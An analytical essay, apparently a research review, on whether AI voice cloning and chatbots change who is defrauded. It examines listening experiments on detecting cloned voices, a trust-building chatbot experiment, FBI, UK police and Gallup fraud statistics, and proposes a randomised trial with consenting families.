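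Gressel and colleagues tested a longer deception. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was actually a program built on commercial chatbots, which made small typing errors, paused before answering and went offline at night. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers installed it for the program and four for the human. The volunteers also rated the program more trustworthy.

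The experiment probably overstates the program's skill as a scammer. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, while real operators have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The two partners also recommended different apps, and nobody risked any money. Still, a program that can hold someone's trust for a week can do a large part of the work that occupied 87% of the Myanmar staff.

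Insiders told the researchers that the compounds had not fully automated this work because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as prices fall. But senior staff take over each target when it is time to collect the money, a stage insiders thought too important to leave to software. People who go along for weeks and then refuse to pay therefore still waste skilled labour. Grandparent rings have a similar problem, because a courier can drive to a house and find the family waiting.

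Chatbots reduce the work of talking to potential victims, which weakens Herley's argument without removing it. Scammers should therefore reach victims who are somewhat more sceptical than before. Chatbots would cause this change even without voice cloning, so the third forecast is better supported as a claim that *cloning* changes little than as a claim that AI changes little.

### More of the same scams

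Researchers who study offenders mostly see AI speeding up familiar work. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They expected that if AI had given criminals new abilities, people on the forums would boast about them or sell them. They found a lot of speculation but little boasting or selling. AI mainly affected activities that were already heavily automated, including fake social media accounts, manipulation of search results and some romance scams. They describe this as "an intensification and scaling" of the existing criminal economy.

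Their explanation is that small criminal businesses struggle most with dull logistics, such as administration, customer management and turning stolen assets into cash, which fits the third view well. But they set out to study the forums, not organised crime groups, which run the compounds and probably the larger impersonation rings. The posts they quote also stop in late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

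Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025), in *ScamGPT*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, call generative AI a "force multiplier for existing scam tactics". They acknowledge that there is very little research on who is most vulnerable to scams that use AI, but say that "the patterns of vulnerability remain the same". Most of the scams they describe are mundane, such as a fake PayPal email or a false job offer. But they also say that AI has made it possible to call people in a relative's cloned voice, and they think automation has made such calls profitable even for small sums, such as the $750 that one family lost.

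Nobody has good enough figures to show whether cloning has changed who is defrauded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that systematic data on how common and how severe such harms are remain limited, partly because embarrassed victims don't report them.

A survey of the general population at least gives a starting point. Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*, questioned 8,369 adults online in twelve countries. On average, 15% of a country's respondents had lost money to a scam in the past year. The rate was 25% in South Africa and 7% in South Korea, and was generally higher in poorer countries (the correlation with national income per person was −0.73).

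Fake online shops and money-making offers were the most common scams. The survey put fake officials, businesses, lovers and grandchildren into a single impersonation category. That category was the most common only in South Korea, at 28%. Most scams began on the internet. Social media accounted for 24% of first contacts, email for 16% and phone calls for 14%.

These results fit the view that who is defrauded depends on lists and payment channels. Money-making scams were more common in poorer countries, and the researchers link South Africa's many job scams to its high unemployment. Victims in poorer countries were also more likely to have paid through a mobile phone, and the researchers suspect that instant payments, which are hard to reverse, are helping scams to grow. But the study covers only twelve countries, which differ in many ways besides income. People described only their most recent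 scam, and many had lost nothing to it.

Repeating the survey would make it more useful. If cloning is changing who is defrauded, impersonation should make up a growing share of scams and phone calls a growing share of first contacts, especially in countries where people post many videos. If the third forecast is right, the mix of scams should follow new payment methods and job markets, regardless of how cloning develops.

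### The people the old script never fooled

The third forecast is weakest on cautious people. Its evidence comes largely from people who fell for the old scams, and a clone may add little for them because they needed so little convincing. Swartz and colleagues write that people are far more likely to trust a familiar voice. In UVA Today's *Q&A*, Swartz adds that AI makes it cheap to target ordinary people with the elaborate personal deceptions that fraudsters once kept for chief executives. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar similarly says that people who think they are too smart for the Nigerian prince scam have been safe partly because more sophisticated cons were too expensive to try on them.

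Suppose callers reach 100 trusting people and 1,000 cautious ones. An actor's voice convinces 80% of the trusting and 5% of the cautious, while a cloned voice convinces all of the trusting and half of the cautious. Of those convinced, 25% of the trusting and 4% of the cautious pay without checking. These figures are invented.

| | Convinced by an actor | Pay | Convinced by a clone | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
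| 100 trusting people | 80 | 20 | 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 cautious people | 50 | 2 | 500 | 20 |
| Total | 130 | 22 | 600 | 45 |

The third forecast holds among trusting people, where cloning adds only five victims to the original twenty. But cautious people rise from 9% to 44% of victims. Each cautious person is still much safer than a trusting one, with a 2% risk, but they make up a large share of the total because there are many of them and the old script had defrauded few.

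By Herley's argument, they have some protection, because the clone also produces many more people who believe the voice and then don't pay (555, compared with 108 for the actor). At a gain of $2,000 per victim, the extra 23 victims are worth $46,000, so the clone is worth using as long as each of the 447 extra false leads costs less than about $100. In a romance scam, a false lead can take weeks of work. In a distress call, it usually takes a few minutes on the phone, which costs far less than $100 unless a courier has already set out.

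## Whether people are fooled by a copy of someone they know

The invented example above assumed that a clone would convince half of all cautious people, while an actor would convince 5%. If the real gain is close to that large, cloning will expose many new families to fake distress calls, as the forecasters of harm diffusion expect. But if a mother can hear that the voice isn't quite her son's, the spread will stall however many voices offenders can copy. Forecasts about companies depend much less on whether a clone can fool someone who knows the voice well, because an accounts clerk may have heard the chief executive only in a few meetings.

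Some experiments on voice clones ask listeners whether two clips come from the same person, and others ask whether a clip is a real recording or a fake. These are different tests, because a clone might sound just like the person it copies but have a faint metallic edge, or sound natural but like a stranger. Someone who answers a distress call is listening for a familiar voice and probably isn't considering whether it is synthetic, yet most experiments ask listeners to spot the fake.

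### Strangers' voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran both tests in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant service, using each speaker's responses to two prompts, probably about ten seconds of speech per person.

In the likeness test, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of the pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83% of the pairs that matched a real clip with its clone, and 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices. The similar voices were the closest matches in the collection, so they are a fair stand-in for a human impostor who happens to sound like the target. The gap between 83% and 11% is the best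 evidence that a clone gives a caller an advantage over an actor. But these listeners had just heard the real voice for comparison, and the clips didn't include the distress of a scam call, such as crying or asking for bail.

In the other test, 300 different listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, while guessing would give 50%.

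In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether clones sound more human than real voices, since viewers often judge generated faces to be real more often than photographs. They made 40 clones from about four minutes of speech each and played them to 50 British listeners, mixed with real recordings. Listeners called 58% of the clones human, and 62% of the real voices. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Neither gap was statistically significant. The repeat also included artificial voices that copied nobody, and listeners called only about 40% of these human, so copying a real person seems to make speech more lifelike as well as more recognisable.

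Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and hesitations from every clip, which took out some of the cues that a voice is real. In Barrington and colleagues' test, the six clips that every listener judged correctly were all real, with background noise, mouth clicks and frequent "um"s. Someone using a cloned voice on a live call would have to produce these sounds or do without them.

| Test | Listeners | Speech used for each copy | Fakes identified | Real voices identified |
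|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Two short responses | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | About 4 minutes | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, all voices together | 50 | About 4 minutes | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | Varied | 71% | 64% |

The last row comes from *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest listening study so far. Visitors to an online game made 35,532 judgments covering 138 speech systems, many of them old and not all of them cloning systems. They identified only 61% of the fakes from commercial services. In a similar game in 2021, players identified 73% of the fakes and 73% of the real voices. The main change in five years is that people distrust real recordings more.

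Scam scripts may make it harder to tell artificial voices from human ones. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of scam calls, half spoken by stock artificial voices and half by human readers. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and often felt fairly confident. But the study used only two human voices and two artificial ones, so the result may depend on those four voices.

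Even the better scores would give people little protection. Suppose half of all calls in which a relative urgently asks for money are fake. At Barrington and colleagues' rates, someone who thinks the voice sounds artificial should raise that estimate from 50% to 65%, and someone who hears nothing wrong should lower it to 37%. In both cases, the sudden request for money is a better reason to check who is calling than how the voice sounds.

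### Voices people have known for years

People can recognise the voices of those close to them from very short sounds. Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan (2022), in *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, recorded 16 couples who had been together for about five years on average. They played each person fragments such as "um" and "mm", about 0.6 seconds long. Listeners chose between their partner, a voice they had just learned in the experiment and an unfamiliar voice. They recognised their partner 91% of the time and the learned voice 64% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

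In another task, the researchers altered the pitch of the voices and the apparent size of the speaker's throat and mouth in steps. Recognition of the partner got worse with every step, while recognition of the learned voice, which was lower to begin with, barely changed. People who know a voice well are apparently stricter about what counts as that voice, so a clone that satisfies strangers could fail with a spouse. But a shift in pitch is a crude change, and the experiment didn't alter rhythm and emphasis, which clones made from short samples tend to miss. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, that people still recognise a familiar speaker when the speaker's voice varies. That tolerance might also help a clone that sounds a little off.

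Few experiments have tested actual clones on people who know the speaker, and their results conflict:

- Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, cloned pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of them rated the clones of their friends as no more trustworthy than real recordings, and sometimes less so. Forty-seven strangers tended to rate the same clones higher than the recordings.
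- Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave an animated character the cloned voice of a lecturer, for 17 students, or of an online creator, for 65 followers. The followers often recognised the creator but remarked on how the voice differed from the original. The cloning software was a few years old.
- *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time. Most of the other studies it reviews, mainly with strangers' voices, found accuracy between 60% and 80%.
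- In CREST's *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family*, the researcher Hope McVean reports that 120 listeners identified 63% of the fakes of Donald Trump and about 73% of the fakes of Linus Sebastian, who is less famous.

McVean suggests that familiarity may make detection worse, but she compares only two speakers, and the Trump fakes may have been better than the other speaker's. Her listeners' comments are more informative. One decided that a clip must be genuine because the speaker was an "idiot". Knowing somebody gives a listener expectations about what they would say as well as how they sound, and an impostor who gets the content right can benefit from those expectations.

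Familiarity probably does help people hear faults, but it also gives them a reason to trust the caller and to pay. Zhang, Xian and Schaub (2025), in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, interviewed seven people who had encountered deepfake fraud and found them most vulnerable when the copied person was a former classmate, a distant relative or a colleague. One woman immediately saw through a fake video of her sister because she knew her sister's mannerisms so well. Seven interviews, with no technical check that the media were fake, can't establish a pattern. But the idea is plausible, and it would change the forecast for families, because copies would work best on people who are close enough to the copied person to help them but don't talk to them often. Many grandparents hear from a grandchild for a few minutes a month, whereas the couples in the 2022 experiment spoke to each other for an average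 of 35 hours a week.

The Japanese parents had known their sons' voices for decades and still accepted strangers as their sons. Listeners in a laboratory try to identify a speaker from a choice of names. On the phone, the caller claims to be the son, gives an excuse for sounding odd and demands a decision, so even a parent who would be very good at the laboratory task may never attempt it.

### Phone lines, tears and older listeners

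No published experiment seems to have played older people a distressed-sounding clone of a relative's voice over a phone line. There is little evidence on each of these conditions separately.

Traditional phone lines cut out sound above about 3,400 hertz, which should hide some of a clone's flaws but also removes detail that a parent might use to recognise a child. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger for familiar voices. Modern mobile calls carry a wider range, so the answer may differ between landlines and smartphones.

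An impostor is probably harder to detect when the cloned voice is crying. Kanber and colleagues describe earlier experiments with recordings of laughs, coughs and cries. Students were better than people who didn't know the lecturers at telling whether two sounds came from the same lecturer, but their accuracy was low, perhaps because they had rarely heard their lecturers laugh. Bhatti and colleagues included both urgent and calm speech, but their speakers were strangers reading a script.

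Müller and Choong found no trend in accuracy with age, but they compared only people aged 18 to 49. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age either, and although their listeners were as old as 77, the average age was 35. Lavan and colleagues cite an experiment in which older adults were less sensitive to artificial speech than younger ones and thought it sounded more natural. If that holds for clones of relatives, older adults, who already lose the most per distress call, would also be the easiest to convince.

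### Faces

People are at least as bad at spotting fake faces as fake voices. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, who correctly identified 62% of audio fakes but only 55.5% of fakes across all media. Work summarised by Barrington and colleagues found that viewers can't tell generated portraits from photographs. Accuracy on video ranges from barely above guessing to more than 80% for fake political speeches.

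Those speeches are a rare test that uses famous people. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that viewers had more trouble judging speeches voiced by software than versions performed by a voice actor, which again suggests that software imitates a voice better than an actor does. There seems to be no comparable test with a relative's face. A virtual kidnapper who texts one altered photograph may not need to make it very realistic, because a still picture shows none of the mannerisms that let the woman in Zhang and colleagues' interviews recognise her sister.

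### From believing to paying

Someone who believes a voice may still not send money. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, researchers asked 4,100 American adults to judge a recording or transcript of one scam call and say whether they would comply. Across five scams, 16.5% said they would or might. The figure was highest, 36%, for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress.

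The voice in that recording can't have belonged to the participants' own sisters, so the 36% measures how well the story works on people who imagine themselves in it. It also includes people who were unsure, and no participant had money at stake. A human voice asking for a donation got a similar 33%. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not people thought the voice was human. That supports the view that compliance depends mostly on the script, though a study without familiar voices could hardly have shown that familiarity matters.

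Live calls are more realistic. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), a program phoned volunteers who had fictitious personal details to protect. It made three calls, each as a different invented character, and did not copy anyone the volunteers knew. The researchers told four groups different amounts about the study. Bhatti and colleagues describe the rate at which the program extracted information as substantial.

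Only one experiment comes close to the grandparent scam. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair, and used the clone to call the other from what looked like the first person's number. The recipients found the call highly persuasive and tended to do what the caller asked. Seven calls are too few to estimate a success rate, and the study didn't compare the clone with a human impostor.

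It also can't separate the effect of the copied voice from that of the caller's number. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran ten versions of a simulated scam on 3,000 people at a university, who didn't know they were in a study, and concluded that a faked caller ID was very effective. Those calls used recorded messages and didn't imitate relatives. Part of the success with the seven pairs may therefore have come from a familiar name on the screen.

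### How much a small difference matters

Suppose a distress call succeeds once in 1,000 attempts with an actor's voice and 1.5 times in 1,000 with a clone. An experiment with seven pairs, or even 700, could not detect that difference, but it matters a great deal when calls cost little to make.

| Calls a day | Victims with an actor's voice (0.10%) | Victims with a clone (0.15%) | Extra victims |
|---|---|---|---|
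| 2,000, by hired callers | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 200,000, by software | 200 | 300 | 100 |

The improvement is 50% in both rows, but with the software it adds 100 victims a day. A small difference can also decide whether anybody makes the calls. If the average victim loses $2,000, a call earns $2.00 with the actor's voice and $3.00 with the clone. If each call costs $2.50, only the clone is profitable, so the number of victims goes from zero to as many as the offender has time for. Margins could well be that thin. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* estimated that the better voice systems would earn an offender $1 to $3 an hour, while a human caller on American wages would lose $27.

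The table favors cloning because it assumes that the offender has a matching voice for every number. If software can link only a tenth of 200,000 numbers to a relative's recording, the offender can make 20,000 cloned calls, which yield 30 victims, compared with 200 for a generic sobbing voice that tries every number. On these figures, cloned calls would have to fool people ten times as often as generic ones to yield as many victims.

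### A trial with consenting families

A randomised trial could measure what cloning adds. Researchers would recruit pairs of relatives, such as a grandparent and an adult grandchild, and get both to agree that a test call might come at some point in the next six months. They would record the grandchild for ten minutes and then assign each family at random to one caller:

- the real grandchild
- a human impostor of the same sex and similar age
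- a clone made from three seconds of speech
- a clone made from 30 seconds
- a clone made from ten minutes, about where the copying of speech habits levelled off in Chen and colleagues' test

Every call would go over an ordinary phone line from an unfamiliar number, so that grandparents couldn't use caller ID to tell who was calling. The caller would describe a mild problem, such as a lost wallet, because an ethics committee should not allow a fake car crash. The caller would then ask the grandparent to send a small sum of the researchers' money to a new account within the hour. The main result would be the share of grandparents who send it without checking.

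Comparing the clones with the human impostor would show how much a copied voice adds to a good story. Comparing the three clones with one another would show whether a few seconds of audio is enough. If the three-second clone did much better than the impostor, the forecast of harm diffusion would have the evidence it lacks. If only the ten-minute clone did, people with little recorded speech would still have some protection. If none of the clones did, cloning would add little to the old script, at least for mild emergencies. The calls from real grandchildren are needed because some grandparents would refuse anybody, and a defence that also turns away the real person has a drawback.

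Detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30% would take about 290 families per group, or nearly 1,500 altogether, which a bank or a government could afford. The trial should also record how often each pair talks, to test the idea that copies work best between people who are only moderately close. It would probably underestimate how often copies succeed, because families who have agreed to a test call are on their guard. That matters less for comparing callers, since every group would have had the same warning.

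## What case files, complaints and surveys show about who is hit

Nobody has run such a trial, so the forecasts have so far been tested only against records of real frauds. Researchers collect published cases, police and regulators count complaints, and pollsters survey the public. All of them learn something about the people who lost money, but few ask whose voice or face the offender copied.

### 167 published cases

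*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) applies an internet-adapted version of routine activity theory to 167 documented cases of fraud with AI or deepfakes worldwide from 2019 to 2025. The number of cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools reached the public. Over the whole period, victims shifted from companies towards individuals. Losses shifted later, with companies bearing most of them at first and individuals a growing share afterwards.

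Forecasters of harm diffusion would expect this order, and so would anyone who accepts Herley's arithmetic, in which cheaper attempts add families to the targets while firms still bring in most of the money. The shift is also consistent with the third view, if fraudsters were robbing individuals all along and some added AI to the same scams after 2022. The views differ on whether AI changed the mix of *all* fraud victims, which a collection of only AI cases can't show.

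The way cases become public could also produce the shift. A fraud becomes a documented case only if somebody writes about it, and the 167 cases documented over seven years average about 24 a year worldwide. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 22,364 that mentioned AI in 2025 alone. Because so small a fraction is published, which cases are documented depends a lot on what reporters find interesting.

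In 2019, a cloned voice made the news because it had cost an energy firm €220,000. A family that got a sobbing call that year would probably have blamed a good actor. By 2025, the same family might suspect a clone, and a local television station might report the call as an AI story. Firms, meanwhile, may keep frauds quiet to avoid alarming customers and shareholders, and editors have already run plenty of stories about fake finance chiefs. In the invented example below, the number of frauds is the same in both years and only the publicity changes.

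| | AI frauds each year | Published in 2019 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Individuals | 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| Individuals' share | 91% | 9% | 80% |

Individuals rise from 9% to 80% of published cases, although they were 91% of the victims throughout. Some of the shift in the real cases must reflect a change in who was targeted, since few criminals could copy a private person's voice in 2019, but the 167 cases can't show how much.

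The finding about losses is even less certain, because a few huge cases make up most of any total. The Hong Kong dating ring took more than the Arup fraud did, and from many people. Adding or dropping one ring like that could change the shape of the whole curve. The individual victims also include people who invested after seeing a fake celebrity, a fraud that has never required copying an obscure person.

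### The China result

The study found large differences between countries and cites China as evidence that targeted regulation can reduce people's exposure to AI fraud. In the theory's terms, the state acts as a guardian. China's rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023, the month Microsoft introduced VALL-E, so comparing the years before and after could be useful.

However, most countries have only a handful of the 167 cases, so a few more or fewer could change a country's ranking. China's count might also be low because its cases are less likely to reach an international collection. Many appear only in Chinese, and the state controls the press. Hong Kong, which has its own laws, publishes its deepfake cases and has some of the world's most famous.

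Such frauds have not stopped in mainland China. OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Cause Financial Harm in China* (2026), a July entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, describes romance scams, telephone fraud and identity theft during online job interviews. Offenders used deepfake videos and automated voices, often against elderly people and job seekers, and the authorities warned that such fraud was escalating. The entry's summary is AI-generated and gives no rate to compare with other countries, but it makes it hard to believe that regulation has solved the problem. Chinese police figures for frauds with and without AI, before and after the rules, would be better evidence. If regulation worked, frauds using AI should have grown more slowly than those without it.

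### Who is copied and who is harmed

Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) distinguishes the person whose likeness an offender used, the "target", from the person who was harmed, the "victim". Most records do not separate the two. The report lists 1,567 incidents from 2025, which researchers compiled from 3,253 news stories, according to Voronoi (2026), a site that publishes data graphics.

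According to Voronoi, deepfakes increasingly harm ordinary people, while the person copied is often a public figure or the voice of a trusted institution. If that is right, harm has spread much further among the people offenders deceive than among the people they copy, since a deepfake of one celebrity can deceive thousands of investors.

The company sells voice generation and tools for detecting fakes, so it has a reason to make the threat look large. Its fraud figures also don't add up:

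| | Corporate fraud | Consumer fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 41 | 289 |
| Incidents with no reported damage | 71% | 83% |
| Documented losses | $74.9 million | $1.34 billion |
| Largest incident | $35 million | $700 million |

The stated total for all fraud is $1.28 billion, which is less than the consumer losses alone. The two lines add up to about $1.41 billion. Overlapping incidents might explain why that sum exceeds the total, but not why consumer losses alone do.

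Even if the figures were consistent, they would not show that consumers are now more lucrative targets than companies. The roughly 49 consumer incidents with a reported loss average about $27 million each, compared with about $6 million for the 12 corporate ones. Few people have $27 million to lose, so most of these consumer incidents must be rings or campaigns with many victims. One of them accounts for more than half of the consumer total. The largest corporate loss, $35 million, equals the sum in the 2020 case of the Hong Kong branch manager, which journalists still retell. This may be a coincidence, or an old case may have been counted as new.

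The list also includes 311 incidents of sexual images, almost as many as the 330 frauds. The sexual images harm the person copied. *Deepfake Threat Report*, which is trade coverage of the list, adds that 46% of the audio fakes were aimed at financial fraud.

Several other counts seem to confirm the pattern, but they agree partly because many of them rest on the same news stories. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted 2,430 deepfake incidents between 2020 and the third quarter of 2026, almost 90% of them from 2024 onwards. It combined Resemble AI's list with those of the OECD and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and misuse. *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes* (Nawrocki, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database alone recorded over a hundred deepfake incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and that impersonation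 for profit was the largest group. In Resemble AI's list, 81% of incidents had coverage from only one outlet, so the totals could move if a few newsrooms changed what they cover.

### Complaints that mention AI

Complaints far outnumber press reports and don't depend on a journalist's interest. The FBI received just over a million in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the bureau had never counted AI complaints separately in the 25 years of its report.

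| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints of that type | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | $30,400 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | $27,200 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
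| Identity theft | 460 | 1.5% | $1.6 million | $3,600 |

Investment fraud accounted for 71% of the money lost. The FBI describes chatbots that hold thousands of conversations at once, and fake videos in which celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures endorse a scheme. These schemes use famous or invented people to deceive private individuals with savings. This supports the forecast that impersonators go where the money is, if that includes retirement accounts as well as company treasuries. It gives little support to the idea that copying obscure people causes most of the harm.

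Business email compromise has the highest average loss of any type in the table but only 135 complaints, which is probably far too low. Prosecutors in the New York case allege that one gang took about $129 million between 2024 and 2026. An even split across the three years would be $43 million in 2025, more than all the AI-related losses the FBI recorded for this kind of fraud, though some of the gang's alleged victims were outside the United States. Accounting staff have no way to tell that a chatbot wrote a polished email, and those who believed the voice on the phone may still think it was a human impostor.

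Distress scams, where a lower data requirement should matter most, account for a little over $5 million, about 0.6% of the AI total. It is unclear from the FBI's wording whether this covers every distress scam or only those with suspected cloning. The second reading is more favorable to the forecast that harm will spread. By comparison, about 725 people reported losing $311.8 million to schemes that sent a courier to collect gold or cash. The callers typically posed as technical support or government officials, not relatives.

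Extortion accounted for 13% of the AI complaints that have a listed crime type but less than half a percent of the losses. Another 763 complaints were about harassment and stalking. People whose face or voice was copied probably complain on their own behalf most often in these categories, for instance when someone threatens them with a fabricated picture.

Analysts label a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence at all. The label would therefore cover someone who lost money to a nonexistent trading robot advertised as AI. Such cases could inflate the investment figure considerably, because promises of AI-powered profits are a common lure. The label would also miss victims who never suspected that they had been fooled by a clone. This omission matters most for distress calls, since a successful clone should leave the victim thinking that a real person was on the line.

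The tables also leave out about 40% of the AI complaints. Every complaint gets exactly one crime type, but the listed types add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and about $799 million of the $893 million in losses. Elsewhere the FBI gives two different counts for AI complaints involving cryptocurrency, 7,623 and 8,712. The overall total is safer to quote than the breakdown, although the missing losses are too small to change the finding that investment fraud had the largest losses.

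### Fewer complaints from older people, more money lost

People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI complaints, or 14%, compared with 20% of all complaints. They lost $352 million, or 39% of the AI losses, compared with 37% of all losses. Their average loss per AI complaint was about $112,000, compared with about $28,000 for everybody else. The gap is narrower across all complaints, where the averages are $38,500 and about $16,300.

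About 1.6% of complaints from people over 60 mention AI, compared with 2.4% of all other complaints and 2.7% of those from children under 18. Either AI reaches younger people more often, or they notice it more often. If older people recognised or named AI only two thirds as often as everyone else, that would explain the entire difference, even if criminals used AI equally often against both groups. For example, a grandmother who sends cash to someone posing as her grandson may never suspect AI, while a younger person might suspect it at once.

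About 22% of all complaints give no age, and the FBI doesn't publish the figure for AI complaints. The older group files 20% of all complaints but about 25% of those that give an age. For its share of AI complaints to reach 25% in the same way, about 45% of them would have to lack an age, twice the overall rate. That seems unlikely, but the table omits 40% of AI complaints, which makes the conclusion less certain. The age data are also unclear for fraud against companies, because a 61-year-old accountant who reports her employer's loss counts as an older complainant.

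These shares can't show a trend because 2025 is the first year with an AI label. But the FBI publishes three years of complaints by crime type for people over 60, and those don't depend on whether anyone noticed the use of AI.

| Complaints from people aged 60 and over | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and romance | 6,740 | 7,626 | 10,188 | +34% |
| Business email compromise | 3,080 | 3,300 | 4,566 | +38% |
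| Investment | 6,443 | 9,448 | 16,926 | +79% |
| Government impersonation | 3,517 | 4,521 | 8,628 | +91% |

The FBI counts grandparent scams in the first row, together with romance scams. If cloned voices of relatives were causing a wave of new fraud, complaints in that row should be growing faster than the rest, but they grew slightly more slowly than older people's complaints overall, which rose by 37%. Complaints about fake officials, who don't need a familiar voice, grew fastest. This is some of the better evidence for the third view, but it is still weak, because romance scams make up most of the row and could hide a sharp rise in grandparent calls. Families who get such calls may also complain to the FTC or the local police instead of the FBI.

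The City of London Police, Britain's lead force for fraud, counted 193 reports in which victims identified AI in the year to March 2025 and 956 in the following year. Total losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, and the average loss rose by about 60%, from £6,200 to £10,000. Harm diffusion should have lowered the typical loss, but a few large cases can raise the average even if the typical loss falls.

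As in the United States, investment fraud made up the largest share of the reports, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos of public figures. Some also believed that criminals had cloned their voices to get into their accounts by telephone. That would be fraud against identity checks, but the victims' belief is the only evidence of cloning. The increase is hard to interpret because public awareness of AI was also growing. The assessment is also the first from Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud, and a new reporting system may prompt people to mention different things.

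### The victims who never complain

Surveys can reach victims who did not file a complaint. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 American adults about scams in 2025. Six percent said they had personally lost money to a scam, which would be about 15.1 million people. Another 4% said someone else in their household had.

Rates in the survey were similar across age groups and higher among people with lower incomes, people of colour and people without a bachelor's degree. The idea that the typical victim is elderly comes largely from the amounts of money lost. The complaint data don't contradict the survey on age, because people over 60 account for 25% of complaints with a known age and about three in ten American adults, so their share of complaints is, if anything, below their share of the population.

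Income is a better test of the forecasts than age. Poor people are no safer than people with money, which counts against the forecast that offenders will deceive more people who have money. The forecast does better if it is about the sums lost. The median loss was $500 and the mean $5,578, so a minority of large losses make up most of the total. Among households earning under $80,000, 58% called the scam a severe or moderate hardship, so even modest sums can hurt a poor household badly.

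Only 13% of the scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The share rose with the victim's loss, from 3% for losses under $125 to 11% for losses up to $2,000 and 20% above that. Complaint data therefore over-represent expensive frauds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people fall victim. Among the younger victims, 400 lose less than $125 and 150 lose $2,000 or more. Among the older victims, 200 lose less than $125 and 350 lose $2,000 or more. At Gallup's reporting rates, about 92 younger and 126 older victims would report to the authorities, so older people would make up 58% of complaints but half of the victims. However, the FBI takes complaints through a website, which may deter some older people from reporting, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

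Unreported fraud explains part of the gap between loss estimates. The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to ThreatMark's *The Perfect Storm*. Gallup estimates losses of $68 billion. The Consumer Federation of America estimates $148 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), but that includes other online crimes. Both its overall total and its $6.3 billion figure for AI-enabled fraud are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI figure adds no separate information about how much AI fraud goes unreported.

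Survey respondents thought that 12 percent of the scams they described involved AI or a deepfake. If that held for all 15.1 million victims, 1.8 million people would believe they had lost money to a scam involving AI, about eighty times as many as told the FBI. That count would include people who spotted an AI-generated product picture in a fake shop, but might miss people fooled by a voice clone too good to notice. Only about one respondent in ten had a scam to describe, so the percentage rests on roughly 60 answers, too few for a meaningful breakdown by age or income. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives another highly uncertain estimate, of about 1.24 million victims of deepfake investment schemes in 2025, and acknowledges that nobody can tell exactly how many of the known complaints qualify.

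The survey shows no sign of a surge in telephone fraud. Fifteen percent of the scams began with a phone call, almost the same as the 14% that Houtti and colleagues found in their earlier survey of twelve countries. Scammers most often posed as technical support (19%), bank employees (15%), officials (14%) and financial advisers (13%), who are usually strangers to the victim.

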